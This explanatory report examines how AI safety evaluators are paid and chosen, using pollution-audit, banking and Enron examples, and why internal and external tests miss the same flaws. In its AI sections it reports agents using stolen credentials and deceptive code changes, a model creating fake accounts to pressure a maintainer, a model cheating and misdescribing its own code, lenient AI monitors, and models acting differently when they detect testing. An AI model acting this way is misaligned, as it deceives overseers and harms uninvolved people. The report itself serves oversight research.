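Under the old system, auditors reported 93% of dust and soot readings as within the limit, while the back-checks showed 59% were above it. The auditors' readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously clean results. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported violations more often at factories in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

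About six months after the last audits, factories in the reformed group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern. When its inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. An honest audit was therefore much riskier for a very dirty factory than for one slightly over the limit.

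The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor who was paid more could still invent readings if nobody checked them, and even with checks, auditors known for leniency would still attract customers if they weren't assigned. Reported pollution jumped in the reformed group when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses helped, but the researchers hadn't randomized the bonuses separately. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years if, for example, the colleges began colluding with the auditors.

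### What carries over to AI

If an AI developer pays its auditor too little to cover a review of the monitoring logs, the auditor has to skip them or lose money, even if its staff are honest.

The back-checks are harder to copy for AI. A college could return to the same chimney and compare two numbers, but AI evaluators have no comparable instrument. METR's own estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied enormously depending on how METR treated cheating, so a very different figure from a second evaluator would not have shown that METR was careless or biased.

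A second team could back-check parts of an AI evaluation by rerunning a random sample of the tests on a stored copy of the model and reading the transcripts to see whether the report described them fairly. Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever pays an inspector secretly changes something to see whether the inspector reports it. For AI, someone could plant a known fault in a test version of a model, such as a tendency to delete logs, and see whether the evaluator finds it. An evaluator that missed the fault might be careless or unlucky, so the payer would need several trials before drawing a conclusion.

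Rerunning tests would do little about the most likely bias in AI evaluations. The Gujarat auditors invented numbers, and nobody has shown that METR or Apollo Research does anything similar. An AI evaluator under pressure is more likely to accept a narrow assignment and carry it out properly. A back-checker who reran the tests would confirm every result and might never notice what the contract left out.

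AI also has far fewer checkers than the experiment, in which 42 audit firms worked in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI, including about 21–50 at METR and 15–20 at Apollo. A lottery among so few organizations could assign specialists in AI deception to assess a biological risk. Each newly assigned evaluator would also have to learn the developer's systems from scratch. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where getting to know a client takes a lot of work, as it would with AI developers.

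The shortage of evaluators may help, because a well-known evaluator has more reputation to lose than one small firm among dozens. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but point out that even highly concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reports reliable without regulatory oversight.

The biggest difference may be enforcement. Gujarat's regulator could have a factory's electricity disconnected, and the factories that cut their pollution were the ones with the most to fear from the regulator. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but no American authority has a comparable general power over frontier models. A better way of choosing and paying evaluators could therefore make American AI audits more accurate without making the models much safer.

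### Swiss banks and their supervisory auditors

A conflict of interest can last long after people have identified it, as Swiss bank supervision shows. The Swiss supervisor, FINMA, relies on private firms to examine banks on its behalf. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has reviewed this arrangement repeatedly, and its *Switzerland Financial Sector Assessment Program Technical Note* (2019) found that external auditors carried out about two-thirds of the supervision program. The banks hired and paid these auditors, who typically also audited the banks' accounts and sold them consulting services.

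A firm examining a bank for FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, could lose three kinds of business by annoying the bank. The IMF concluded that this arrangement affected the objectivity of supervision, and recommended that FINMA start hiring and paying the auditors itself within three to five years.

In 2025 the IMF was still recommending that FINMA be given the power to set the scope of these audits and pay for them (Seal and O'Doherty, 2025, *Switzerland Financial Sector Assessment Program Detailed Assessment of Observance*). The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, has also urged FINMA to consider appointing and paying the auditors directly, according to the Swiss news site finews.

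Seal and O'Doherty do not think changing who pays would be enough. The audits can establish whether a bank has the required controls, but they are poorly suited to judging future risks and can't address failures of management. Seal and O'Doherty want FINMA to rely on the audits much less and eventually stop using them. They also found that FINMA had clearly understood the weaknesses of Credit Suisse, the large bank that collapsed and merged with UBS in 2023, but had lacked the legal power to make it fix them. Credit Suisse's collapse is therefore weak evidence against the way banks paid their auditors, though the conflict of interest is real.

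Illinois will have a similar arrangement from 2028, when developers must hire the auditors whose reports the state receives. The state will also have fewer other ways to check developers than Switzerland has to check banks, since FINMA can send its own staff into the largest ones.

### Evaluators who refuse payment and evaluators who charge

An evaluator can reduce its conflict of interest by taking no money from developers. METR, a nonprofit, has not accepted funding from AI companies and does not take donations from employees of frontier developers. Its money comes mainly from foundations and individual donors, with some from the UK AI Security Institute and from a small contract with the EU's AI Office.

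METR accepts free use of the companies' models for evaluations and for its own research and engineering. This access can be worth a great deal, as it was in the investigation at OpenAI, and it would be hard to replace if a developer withdrew it. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has acknowledged that free access gives METR conflicting incentives. At the time, METR was still open to donations from some employees of AI developers, as long as these donations made up less than half of its funding. Its policy has since become stricter.

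An evaluator that refuses developers' money still needs their cooperation. This is partly why METR let companies withdraw unnoticed from its four-company assessment.

METR's policy also has drawbacks. Barnes says that METR competes for researchers with AI companies whose pay has risen enormously, and that fundraising limits how many people it can hire. Donors can also introduce bias. Those who give because they fear a catastrophe may find an alarming result more worth funding than a reassuring one, though METR has published plenty of reassuring conclusions.

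Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market price for its evaluations, arguing in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that a lasting evaluation industry has to pay its evaluators. It refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and any other grants or investments from organizations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

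These rules remove the crudest incentives, but Apollo would still lose income if a developer stopped hiring it. Apollo advised against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, which shows that a paid evaluator can deliver very unwelcome findings. Relying on every new firm in a growing market to do the same would be unwise.

### The accord's undefined auditor

The White House accord lets the companies choose between such arrangements. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to do them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and would probably gain from a rule requiring accredited assessors.

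The criticism is still sound. Desai gives the example of a firm that helped design a developer's safety controls and then assesses them. If the firm also agrees to a narrow scope, it can issue a favorable report that customers mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. The accord does not clearly rule this out.

Desai wants assessors to disclose their commercial relationships before work begins, meet minimum qualifications and have someone independent review their work. The companies could write all of this into the control standards due in January. Disclosure would be the easiest part, but it wouldn't stop a developer from choosing the most lenient of several firms with no conflicts to disclose.

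### An oversight board for AI auditors

Raji and colleagues propose a board that sets standards for AI auditors and disciplines those who break them. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 to oversee the auditors of American public companies. They cite a study finding that auditors subject to PCAOB inspections did better work than those the board could not inspect. The auditors it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

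Brundage and colleagues would let such a board certify AI auditors, examine the quality of their audits and revoke their credentials. This could partly make up for the lack of a reliable measure of how dangerous a model is, because the board's inspectors could judge an audit without one. They could read the evaluator's working papers and ask why a failed test had disappeared between the first draft and the last, or why nobody had asked for the monitoring logs. However, the board would need technical staff and would have to recruit them from the same small pool as the evaluators and developers.

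### Assignment and pooled funds

An oversight board would not by itself stop developers from picking their auditors. Raji and colleagues therefore see significant benefits in having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or in paying auditors from a central fund. For AI, the regulator or accreditation body could match evaluators to risks by expertise and choose at random only where several were qualified. Some candidates could come from California's new registry of AI auditors.

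The developer would need a way to object to an evaluator with poor security or a stake in a competitor. The number of vetoes would have to be limited, because unlimited vetoes would let the developer choose its own evaluator again. The developer would also have to give the assigned evaluator adequate access. Otherwise it could accept the evaluator and then withhold records.

Replacing auditors regularly might stop them from becoming too friendly with a client, but Raji and colleagues describe mixed evidence. One study of financial auditors found few benefits from changing the partner in charge. However, companies corrected more of their past accounts in the two years after a change, which suggests that the new partners noticed old mistakes. A new auditor also lacks what its predecessor had learned. Because there are so few AI evaluators, it would be more practical to replace the lead person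 every few years than the whole organization.

Brundage and colleagues list possible sources of money, including a levy on the industry, a pool run by a regulator, business customers in high-risk sectors, and insurers. An insurer wants an accurate estimate of risk because it loses money when the estimate is too low. But this incentive weakens for catastrophes that the policy excludes or that would cause losses too large for the insurer to cover. A levy doesn't have this weakness, though someone needs the power to make every developer pay it.

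Brundage and colleagues don't recommend a particular model, because there is little evidence about any of them beyond experiments like Gujarat's, but they want progress toward an alternative by the end of 2026. The six companies in the accord are due to hire their own auditors by the same date.

### Revenue limits and cooling-off periods

Other safeguards work even if developers keep hiring and paying their auditors. In other industries, rules often treat an auditor as too dependent on a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that frontier AI auditors could stay below those limits. An evaluator that earned all its income in equal shares from the six accord companies would get almost 17% from each. It would need other clients, a higher limit or some funding from a pool.

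Individual evaluators can have conflicts of interest even when their employer does not. An evaluator who hopes to join OpenAI next year may hesitate to embarrass it, and one who has just left may be assessing a former colleague's work. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. They also want lead auditors not to own shares directly in the company they audit, though former employees of a private company may be unable to sell theirs quickly.

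A long cooling-off period could exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues would let a recent employee work on a narrow technical question under a lead auditor who has no such ties to the developer. For example, a former Anthropic engineer could explain how the company's monitoring software records an alert, while someone else decided whether the monitoring was good enough.

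A developer could also make it harder to punish its auditor for an unwelcome report, even without a new law. A committee of independent board members, instead of managers, could hire the auditor for three years at a fixed fee and publish the reason for any early dismissal. The company would still choose and pay its own checker, but a single unwelcome report would no longer put the auditor's income for the next year at risk.

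## Why internal and external tests can miss the same dangers

An external evaluator can have a secure income, good access and no conflicts of interest, and still miss the same dangers as the developer's own staff. This is called correlated failure, which means that two checks miss the same problem more often than they would if they were independent. An external evaluator adds less when failures are correlated, because a second check helps only when it catches something the first missed.

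### Why miss rates don't simply multiply

Suppose a developer's tests miss 20% of the dangerous flaws in its models, and an outside evaluator's tests also miss 20%. If the misses were independent, only 4% of the flaws would escape both. But some flaws are hard for anyone to find, so a flaw that escapes the developer's tests is usually more likely than others to escape the evaluator's, which raises the share that escapes both above 4%.

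To allow for this, let a(x) be the chance that the inside test misses a particular flaw x, and b(x) the chance that the outside test misses it. If the two teams work separately, the chance that both miss this flaw is a(x) × b(x). The average of that product over all flaws usually differs from the product of the two averages, and the difference is the covariance of a and b. So, for a flaw picked at random:

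chance that both miss = mean(a) × mean(b) + covariance(a, b)

The covariance is positive when flaws that are hard for one test to detect tend to be hard for the other, and negative when they tend to be easy for the other.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flaws, 800 are easy to find and 200 are hard. The internal test misses 5% of the easy flaws and 80% of the hard ones, or 40 easy and 160 hard flaws, which is 20% of the total. The table compares three external tests the developer could add.

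| Outside test | Share it misses alone | Easy flaws both miss | Hard flaws both miss | Share both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same strengths as the inside test (misses 5% of easy flaws, 80% of hard ones) | 20% | 2 | 128 | 13% |
| Same strengths, but twice as good (2.5% and 40%) | 10% | 1 | 64 | 6.5% |
| Opposite strengths (23.75% and 5%) | 20% | 9.5 | 8 | 1.75% |

Two independent tests would both miss 4% of flaws. With the similar test, the covariance adds nine percentage points, for a total of 13%. With the opposite test, it subtracts 2.25 points, leaving 1.75%. Halving the similar evaluator's miss rate still leaves 6.5% of flaws undiscovered, nearly four times as many as with the opposite evaluator, who is no better than the developer overall but is good at different things. An evaluator with different strengths can therefore find more of the flaws the developer misses than a better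 evaluator with similar strengths.

The formula also assumes that the teams don't influence each other. If the evaluator reads the developer's report first and searches only where it points, both may miss even more dangers than the formula predicts.

### Twenty-seven programs for one job

The mathematics comes from work on software for aircraft and nuclear plants. Engineers had proposed having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote, expecting that they would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separately written versions could still fail together more often than chance would predict, because some situations are harder to program for than others. Landing an aircraft in violent wind, for example, is harder than level flight on a calm day. Littlewood and Miller (1989),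 in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. They found that using different methods reduces joint failures, and could in theory make them rarer than if the versions failed independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random trials before the researchers ran it on a million more. They took the correct answers from a 28th program, which had already been through several million trials.

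The 27 programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the roughly 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the programmers made the same mistakes. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. Others forgot one of the two ways in which three points can form a straight line. Programmers at the two universities had faults in common, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other people's programs.

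Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the voting method, and three of his former students objected that the students who wrote the programs had worked casually and tested too little. They argued that a stricter process would have removed most of the faults, and that their own experiments had come out differently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* pointed out that the UCLA team's main experiment had counted identical mistakes in the code without testing whether the programs failed at the same time. Two quite different mistakes can make programs fail on the same input. The reply also cited a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, run by a team that included one of the critics, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently.

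That replication answers the question about the quality of the students better than anything either side wrote. A stricter process might still reduce joint failures, but the critics had no controlled experiment to show it. Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence had failed for one fairly small program.

The extra versions also made failures much rarer. A single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, while a majority in a group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the figure for the group would have been roughly one. Someone who multiplied the failure rates would have been right to want three versions but would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

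### Two ways to check a railway signal

AI evaluators search one model for flaws rather than writing rival versions of it, but Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) showed in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* that the same mathematics applies to both. Running the same kind of check twice always does worse than independence predicts, unless every flaw is equally hard to find.

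They illustrated this with an earlier experiment on railway signalling software. Researchers trained half of 88 computer science students to read code and the other half to test how the software behaved, then planted eight faults in each of two programs. The results cover 27 code readers and 36 testers. In the second program, 15% of the readers but 94% of the testers missed one fault, while 81% of the readers and 28% of the testers missed another.

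On those figures, two readers would miss 25.3% of the second program's faults and two testers would miss 32.9%. A reader and a tester would miss 17.9%, less than the 21.7% expected if their misses were independent. In the first program, the readers' and testers' weaknesses overlapped slightly, but the mixed pair still missed only 19.9%, compared with 23.5% for two readers and 28.2% for two testers.

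Sixteen planted faults and a few dozen students are thin evidence for any particular number. Mixing methods also isn't always better, because two rounds of a very good method can find more faults than one good round and one poor one. The figures count every fault equally, but an AI evaluator who finds twenty minor flaws that the developer missed may add less safety than one who finds a single way for the model to escape its test environment.

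### Where AI tests overlap

Developers and evaluators often start from the same list of dangers. The EU Code of Practice, for example, names four risks that every signatory must assess. If neither side tests for some other danger, both will miss it, however accurate their tests are. METR found that during the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had set up themselves. Neither a developer nor an outside evaluator could have discovered this behavior by testing one agent at a time.

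Shared benchmarks cause a similar problem. The agents in that incident were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, and some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible to solve in the way the instructions required. A developer and an outside evaluator who both used ExploitGym would mistake failures on those tasks for a lack of skill, and their matching scores would seem to confirm each other.

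Internal and external tests also tend to happen at the same time. Outsiders have usually tested models in the weeks before a release, according to Apollo Research. That is also when a developer has most reason to run its full set of tests. Both will miss a flaw that shows up only after months of use. They will also miss a flaw in a model that never reaches pre-release testing, such as the research prototype that OpenAI says drove the July attack.

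Outsiders also depend on what the developer tells them about training, monitoring and past incidents. If the developer's staff misunderstand their own system, both the internal and external assessments will include the mistake. Evaluators can uncover some of these mistakes by asking questions. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic for details about how it had trained a model, and Anthropic discovered that its first statement had been wrong. But evaluators can ask only about statements that look doubtful.

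METR and OpenAI each published an account of the July attack. METR worked from records that OpenAI supplied, and OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's investigation. METR did not see OpenAI's report beforehand or check its claims. A statement that appears in both accounts therefore has less support than it would if two separate investigations had found it.

Staff who move between developers and evaluators may carry assumptions with them. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, has hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These hires know where a developer's weak points are likely to be, which is a large advantage, but they may also have learned from their former employers to regard certain dangers as far-fetched. How much this matters in AI is unknown. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes even though they worked on opposite sides of the United States,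 so keeping the two groups of staff separate would probably not solve the problem completely.

### Reading the evidence with the developer's own model

After the July attack, METR used what it calls "often-unreliable AI agents" to read most of the transcripts. The agents reading the transcripts ran on OpenAI's models, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of the agents in the incident had also run on Sol.

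In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The AI that summarized the transcript for METR did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. METR had a second AI agent review the episode, and that agent suggested the first summary may have *overstated* the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change and the repository's owner might have approved it too.

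METR saw no outright lying by either reader and had no specific evidence that they were playing down the behavior on purpose. The simpler explanation is that models with similar training make similar judgments, including lenient ones about each other. Even unintentional leniency harms an investigation. METR noticed this misleading summary, but nobody knows how many others it accepted. If the developer also uses the same model to monitor its agents, an episode that passes the internal check will probably pass the external one too.

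Adding more copies of the reader does little about this, because five copies of one model are close to five rounds of the same check, the case where the covariance is never negative. Extra copies are still tempting because they are cheap. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of a program again for the same reason, now that language models have made each version cheap.

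METR had no good alternative in the time available. People could have read a few dozen of the transcripts carefully, but they would probably have missed the scale of the agents' cooperation, which was visible only across tens of thousands of messages.

### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness can distort both internal and external test results. Suppose a tenth of a model's flaws appear only when it detects no signs of testing. If it detects such signs in every test, the developer and the external evaluator will both miss those flaws, and so will any additional evaluators.

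Models now very often recognize that they are being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

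But a model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, although most people fear that models will do better in them. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test had a large effect, raising its success rate if the stated purpose was right and lowering it if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps were also those that most often stated a wrong purpose, so they may have been responding sensibly to a test they had misunderstood.

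A small experiment on Anthropic's models points to a more worrying effect. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, ran models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behavior. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but the earlier Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result is compatible with the OpenAI study, though, because the added line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured.

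If the effect is real, a falling rate of bad behavior could come from better training or from models' awareness that they are being tested, and ordinary tests can't separate the two. Anthropic and the UK institute have already disagreed over such a case. In July 2026, during the institute's hacking tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test. Nobody was harmed. The institute and Anthropic analyzed the behavior separately, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about whether training or awareness explains why newer models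 did better. Such awareness may have affected both teams' results, even though they worked separately.

A model's awareness of being tested also gives developers an excuse for bad results, since a model that attacks someone it believes to be fictional may seem harmless. The institute's researchers advise against accepting this excuse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the July test in simulation and found that Mythos 5 often decided its targets were simulated for reasons that didn't hold up. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They saw similar results in other companies' models. Evaluators should therefore still treat bad behavior as important evidence when the model suspected a test, but give less weight to good behavior under the same suspicion,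 whether the developer or an outside evaluator observed it.

### What it costs to make tests differ

The most direct remedy is for the developer and the evaluator to deliberately divide the methods between them. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which someone actively tries to expose bad behavior. If the developer relies mainly on fixed tests, the evaluator could focus on monitoring records and adversarial auditing. Littlewood and Miller's mathematics supports spreading the effort evenly when no method is clearly better. With five rounds of checking and three such methods, using two methods twice and the third once should work better than using one method three times and the others once each.

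An evaluator that uses a completely different test can't confirm the developer's results, because if the two conflict, it can't tell whether the difference comes from the model or the method. A sensible compromise is to rerun a small random sample of the developer's tests and use the remaining time for different ones.

Evaluators can also write their own list of dangers before they read the developer's, then compare the two. This costs little money but takes days out of a short test window, and evaluators who work without the developer's explanations make mistakes. METR at first thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a project. It learned only on its third visit to OpenAI that this was the name of an agent, which turned out to be coordinating hundreds of others.

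Comparing a model's behavior in tests and in real use is a good way to learn whether it behaves differently under evaluation, and OpenAI has begun to track that difference. But evidence from real use comes only after someone has started using the model, which may be too late. Outsiders would also need to see records of customers' or employees' work, which raises privacy problems that an artificial test avoids. Records from the developer's internal use would be available earlier and expose fewer people, but they may not resemble what customers do.

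To avoid relying on the same AI model as the developer to read transcripts, the evaluator could use another company's model. The developer would then have to send some of its most sensitive records to a competitor's servers. Running an openly available model on the developer's own computers would avoid that, but the model might be a weaker reader. Models from different companies may also miss the same problems, since they learn from much of the same text. People should therefore read a random sample of the transcripts before seeing the AI reader's summary, and report how often they disagreed with it. They have to read the underlying record as well as the tested model's description of its own work. When peralice skimmed the runs that a grader had marked as cheating, Fable 5.2's explanations made the grader look faulty, but closer inspection showed that Fable had misdescribed the numbers in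 its own code.

None of these measures shows how much internal and external tests overlap in what they miss. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) accept that separate versions of a program can't be assumed to fail independently, but say the actual dependence is hard to measure. A developer could try to measure it by planting 100 known flaws in test models and having its own staff and the external evaluator search for them separately. If each team missed 20 flaws and only four were the same, their misses would look independent. If 13 were the same, the evaluator would be catching far fewer of the flaws the developer missed than its own 20% miss rate would suggest.

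Training models with planted flaws and hiring scarce specialists for weeks would cost money, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. The developer could only plant flaws that somebody had already thought of, so the exercise would give no estimate for unforeseen dangers.

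## Enron and Wirecard: auditors and supervisors failing together

Past disasters can also show in detail how checks fail together, because investigators can establish what each checker saw. The American energy company Enron went bankrupt on 2 December 2001, and the German payments company Wirecard filed for insolvency on 25 June 2020. Accounting firms had approved both companies' accounts for years, and public authorities were supposed to police those accounts. The checks missed the same problems, as the joint-miss formula allows, largely because checkers relied on work they believed someone else had done. Two notorious failures aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

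### How Enron hid debts and losses

Enron traded contracts for gas, electricity and other commodities, a business that depended on a good credit rating. Its managers therefore wanted the accounts to show low debt and steady profits. They did this largely through special purpose entities, companies set up for a narrow task such as holding a single asset.

Accounting rules let Enron leave an entity's debts off its balance sheet if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in at least 3% of its assets. For example, if an entity bought a power plant from Enron for $100 million, and an outsider controlled the entity and risked $3 million, the entity could borrow the other $97 million without any of that debt appearing in Enron's accounts. If the outsider worked for Enron, or got the $3 million back early, the debt belonged on Enron's books. By October 2000, affiliates outside the balance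 sheet held about $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

Four entities called the Raptors were meant to insure Enron against losses on its investments. A partnership called LJM2, run by Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, put $30 million into each and took out about $40 million within six months. After that, a Raptor owned little except claims on Enron's shares. If an Enron investment lost value, the Raptor owed Enron money that it could pay only with Enron's own stock. In *Report of Investigation*, Powers, Troubh and Winokur (2002) described this as Enron "hedging risk with itself". They believed such deals had inflated Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over five quarters. In November 2001 Enron also admitted accounting errors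 involving other partnerships. Correcting them cut its reported profits for 1997–2000 by $508 million, or about a fifth.

Powers and the other two investigators were Enron directors, and one of them, Herbert Winokur, had chaired the finance committee that approved some of the deals. They couldn't compel anyone to testify, and Fastow and two other central figures refused to answer most or all of their questions. The investigators still concluded that the board had failed in its oversight. The Senate subcommittee, which had subpoena powers and over a million pages of documents, judged the board more harshly.

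### Andersen's private doubts

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron's accounts, did internal audit work for the company and advised on the design of its most complex deals. In 2000 Enron paid it about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Powers and colleagues found that Andersen had earned $5.7 million for advising on Fastow's partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, and a related entity, Chewco. In the three lines model, Andersen was helping the first line, doing part of the third line's job and checking both from outside. Enron's directors found this reassuring and called it "an integrated audit".

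Andersen's own experts were less comfortable. When Fastow proposed the first partnership in May 1999, one of them, Benjamin Neuhausen, wrote to David Duncan, the partner in charge of the Enron account, that the idea meant "conflicts galore". He wondered why any director in their right mind would approve it. Duncan agreed, and replied that he had made Andersen's acceptance conditional on approval by Enron's chief executive and board.

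Duncan was counting on the directors to stop a bad proposal, and the directors later told Senate investigators that they had relied on Andersen. Each side could therefore treat the other's approval as evidence that the deal was sound, even though Andersen thought it was a bad idea and the board approved it with little discussion.

Another Andersen specialist, Carl Bass, objected to Enron's accounting from 1999 onwards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Auditor Complained About Enron in 1999*. Bass, who worked in the unit that advised the firm's auditors on difficult questions, challenged, among other things, a $50 million gain that Enron wanted to report on a deal with the video rental chain Blockbuster. Fox News' *Andersen Whistleblower Was Removed* quotes an Andersen executive's handwritten note: "Client sees need to replace Carl." In March 2001 Andersen took Bass off the Enron account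 at Enron's request. Enron's directors said nobody had told them.

A month earlier, 14 senior Andersen partners had met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflicts of interest, the size of the deals with his partnerships and whether the board understood them. They kept Enron, partly because they thought Andersen had "the appropriate people and processes in place" to manage the risk, and those people included Bass.

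### What Enron's directors assumed

Andersen warned Enron's board at an audit committee meeting in London in February 1999, where it gave directors a one-page list of accounting issues, each rated high risk in at least one respect. Duncan wrote in his notes for the meeting that many of Enron's practices "push limits" and that others might take a different view. The lawyer for a colleague who attended confirmed that this was discussed. Robert Jaedicke, the committee's chairman, remembered hearing that the deals were complex, but not that they pushed limits.

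Whatever Duncan's exact words were, Andersen did not recommend any change, and it approved the accounts every year. It gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. When an auditor calls a practice risky but still signs the accounts, directors have a good excuse to ignore the warning. Jaedicke testified that Andersen's auditors usually expressed comfort with the deals when the committee asked about them, even without managers in the room.

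The board also waived the company's code of conduct so that Fastow could run partnerships that did business with Enron. Directors believed that other people would keep the deals fair.

| Checker | What directors believed | What the investigations found |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president | He reviewed the deals and Fastow's earnings from them | He said he had no duty to approve the deals, and he didn't ask what Fastow had actually earned, which was more than $30 million |
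| The chief accounting and risk officers | They approved every deal | They considered narrow questions of procedure or risk, and neither judged whether a deal was fair to Enron |
| The law firm Vinson & Elkins | It had read the document used to attract investors to LJM2 and would report any problem | It raised none, though the document named two more Enron officers who had no permission to take part |
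| The board's audit committee | It reviewed the deals every year | It spent 15 to 30 minutes a year on a short list of deals and never asked for an approval form |

Senior officers were supposed to sign an approval form that included a checklist for making sure prices were fair. But some deals went ahead without the form or the required signatures, and none of the three executives routinely judged whether Enron was getting a fair price. In at least 13 deals, the negotiators on both sides reported to Fastow.

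The directors could have learned much of this by reading a few documents. One director received the document for LJM2's investors in the post and threw it away unread. In May 2000 the finance committee heard that LJM2 expected to return about 18% a year. Five months later, the partnership claimed 69% in a report to its own investors, but no director asked to see the report.

In August 2001 Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice president, warned the chairman, Kenneth Lay, in a letter that accounting scandals could bring the company down. She singled out the Raptors. In October, Vinson & Elkins told the board that a preliminary inquiry into an anonymous employee's concerns had found nothing worth pursuing. The outside directors said they saw the letter only after Enron had begun to collapse.

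### The regulator and the rating agencies

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American companies' disclosures, aimed to review each company's annual report once every three years, counting from the end of the previous review. It finished reviewing Enron's 1997 report in February 1999, so Enron was not due for another review until 2002. The Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Financial Oversight of Enron* (2002) found that the SEC had not reviewed any of the reports for 1998, 1999 or 2000, the years in which Fastow's partnerships and the Raptors appeared. The SEC marked the 2001 report for review, but that report was not due until four months after the bankruptcy.

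Enron's 2000 report, filed in April 2001, contained a nearly unintelligible footnote about deals with an unnamed "Related Party", which turned out to be LJM2, and listed more than 50 pages of affiliates. Securities experts told the committee's staff that such details, along with Enron's extraordinary growth, should have attracted attention. The staff conceded that a review of that report could have done little more than hasten the collapse. Regular reviews over several years would have had a better chance.

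The SEC relied on boards and auditors to catch problems first, although it had reasons to doubt them. In 1998 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that managers, auditors and analysts were playing "a game of nods and winks" over company profits. In 2000 the SEC proposed to stop accounting firms from selling much of their consulting to companies they audited. Enron's chairman, Kenneth Lay, wrote to Levitt to oppose the idea, at the urging and with the help of Enron's auditor, Andersen. After the profession and Congress objected, the SEC adopted a rule that mainly required companies to disclose the fees they paid their auditors.

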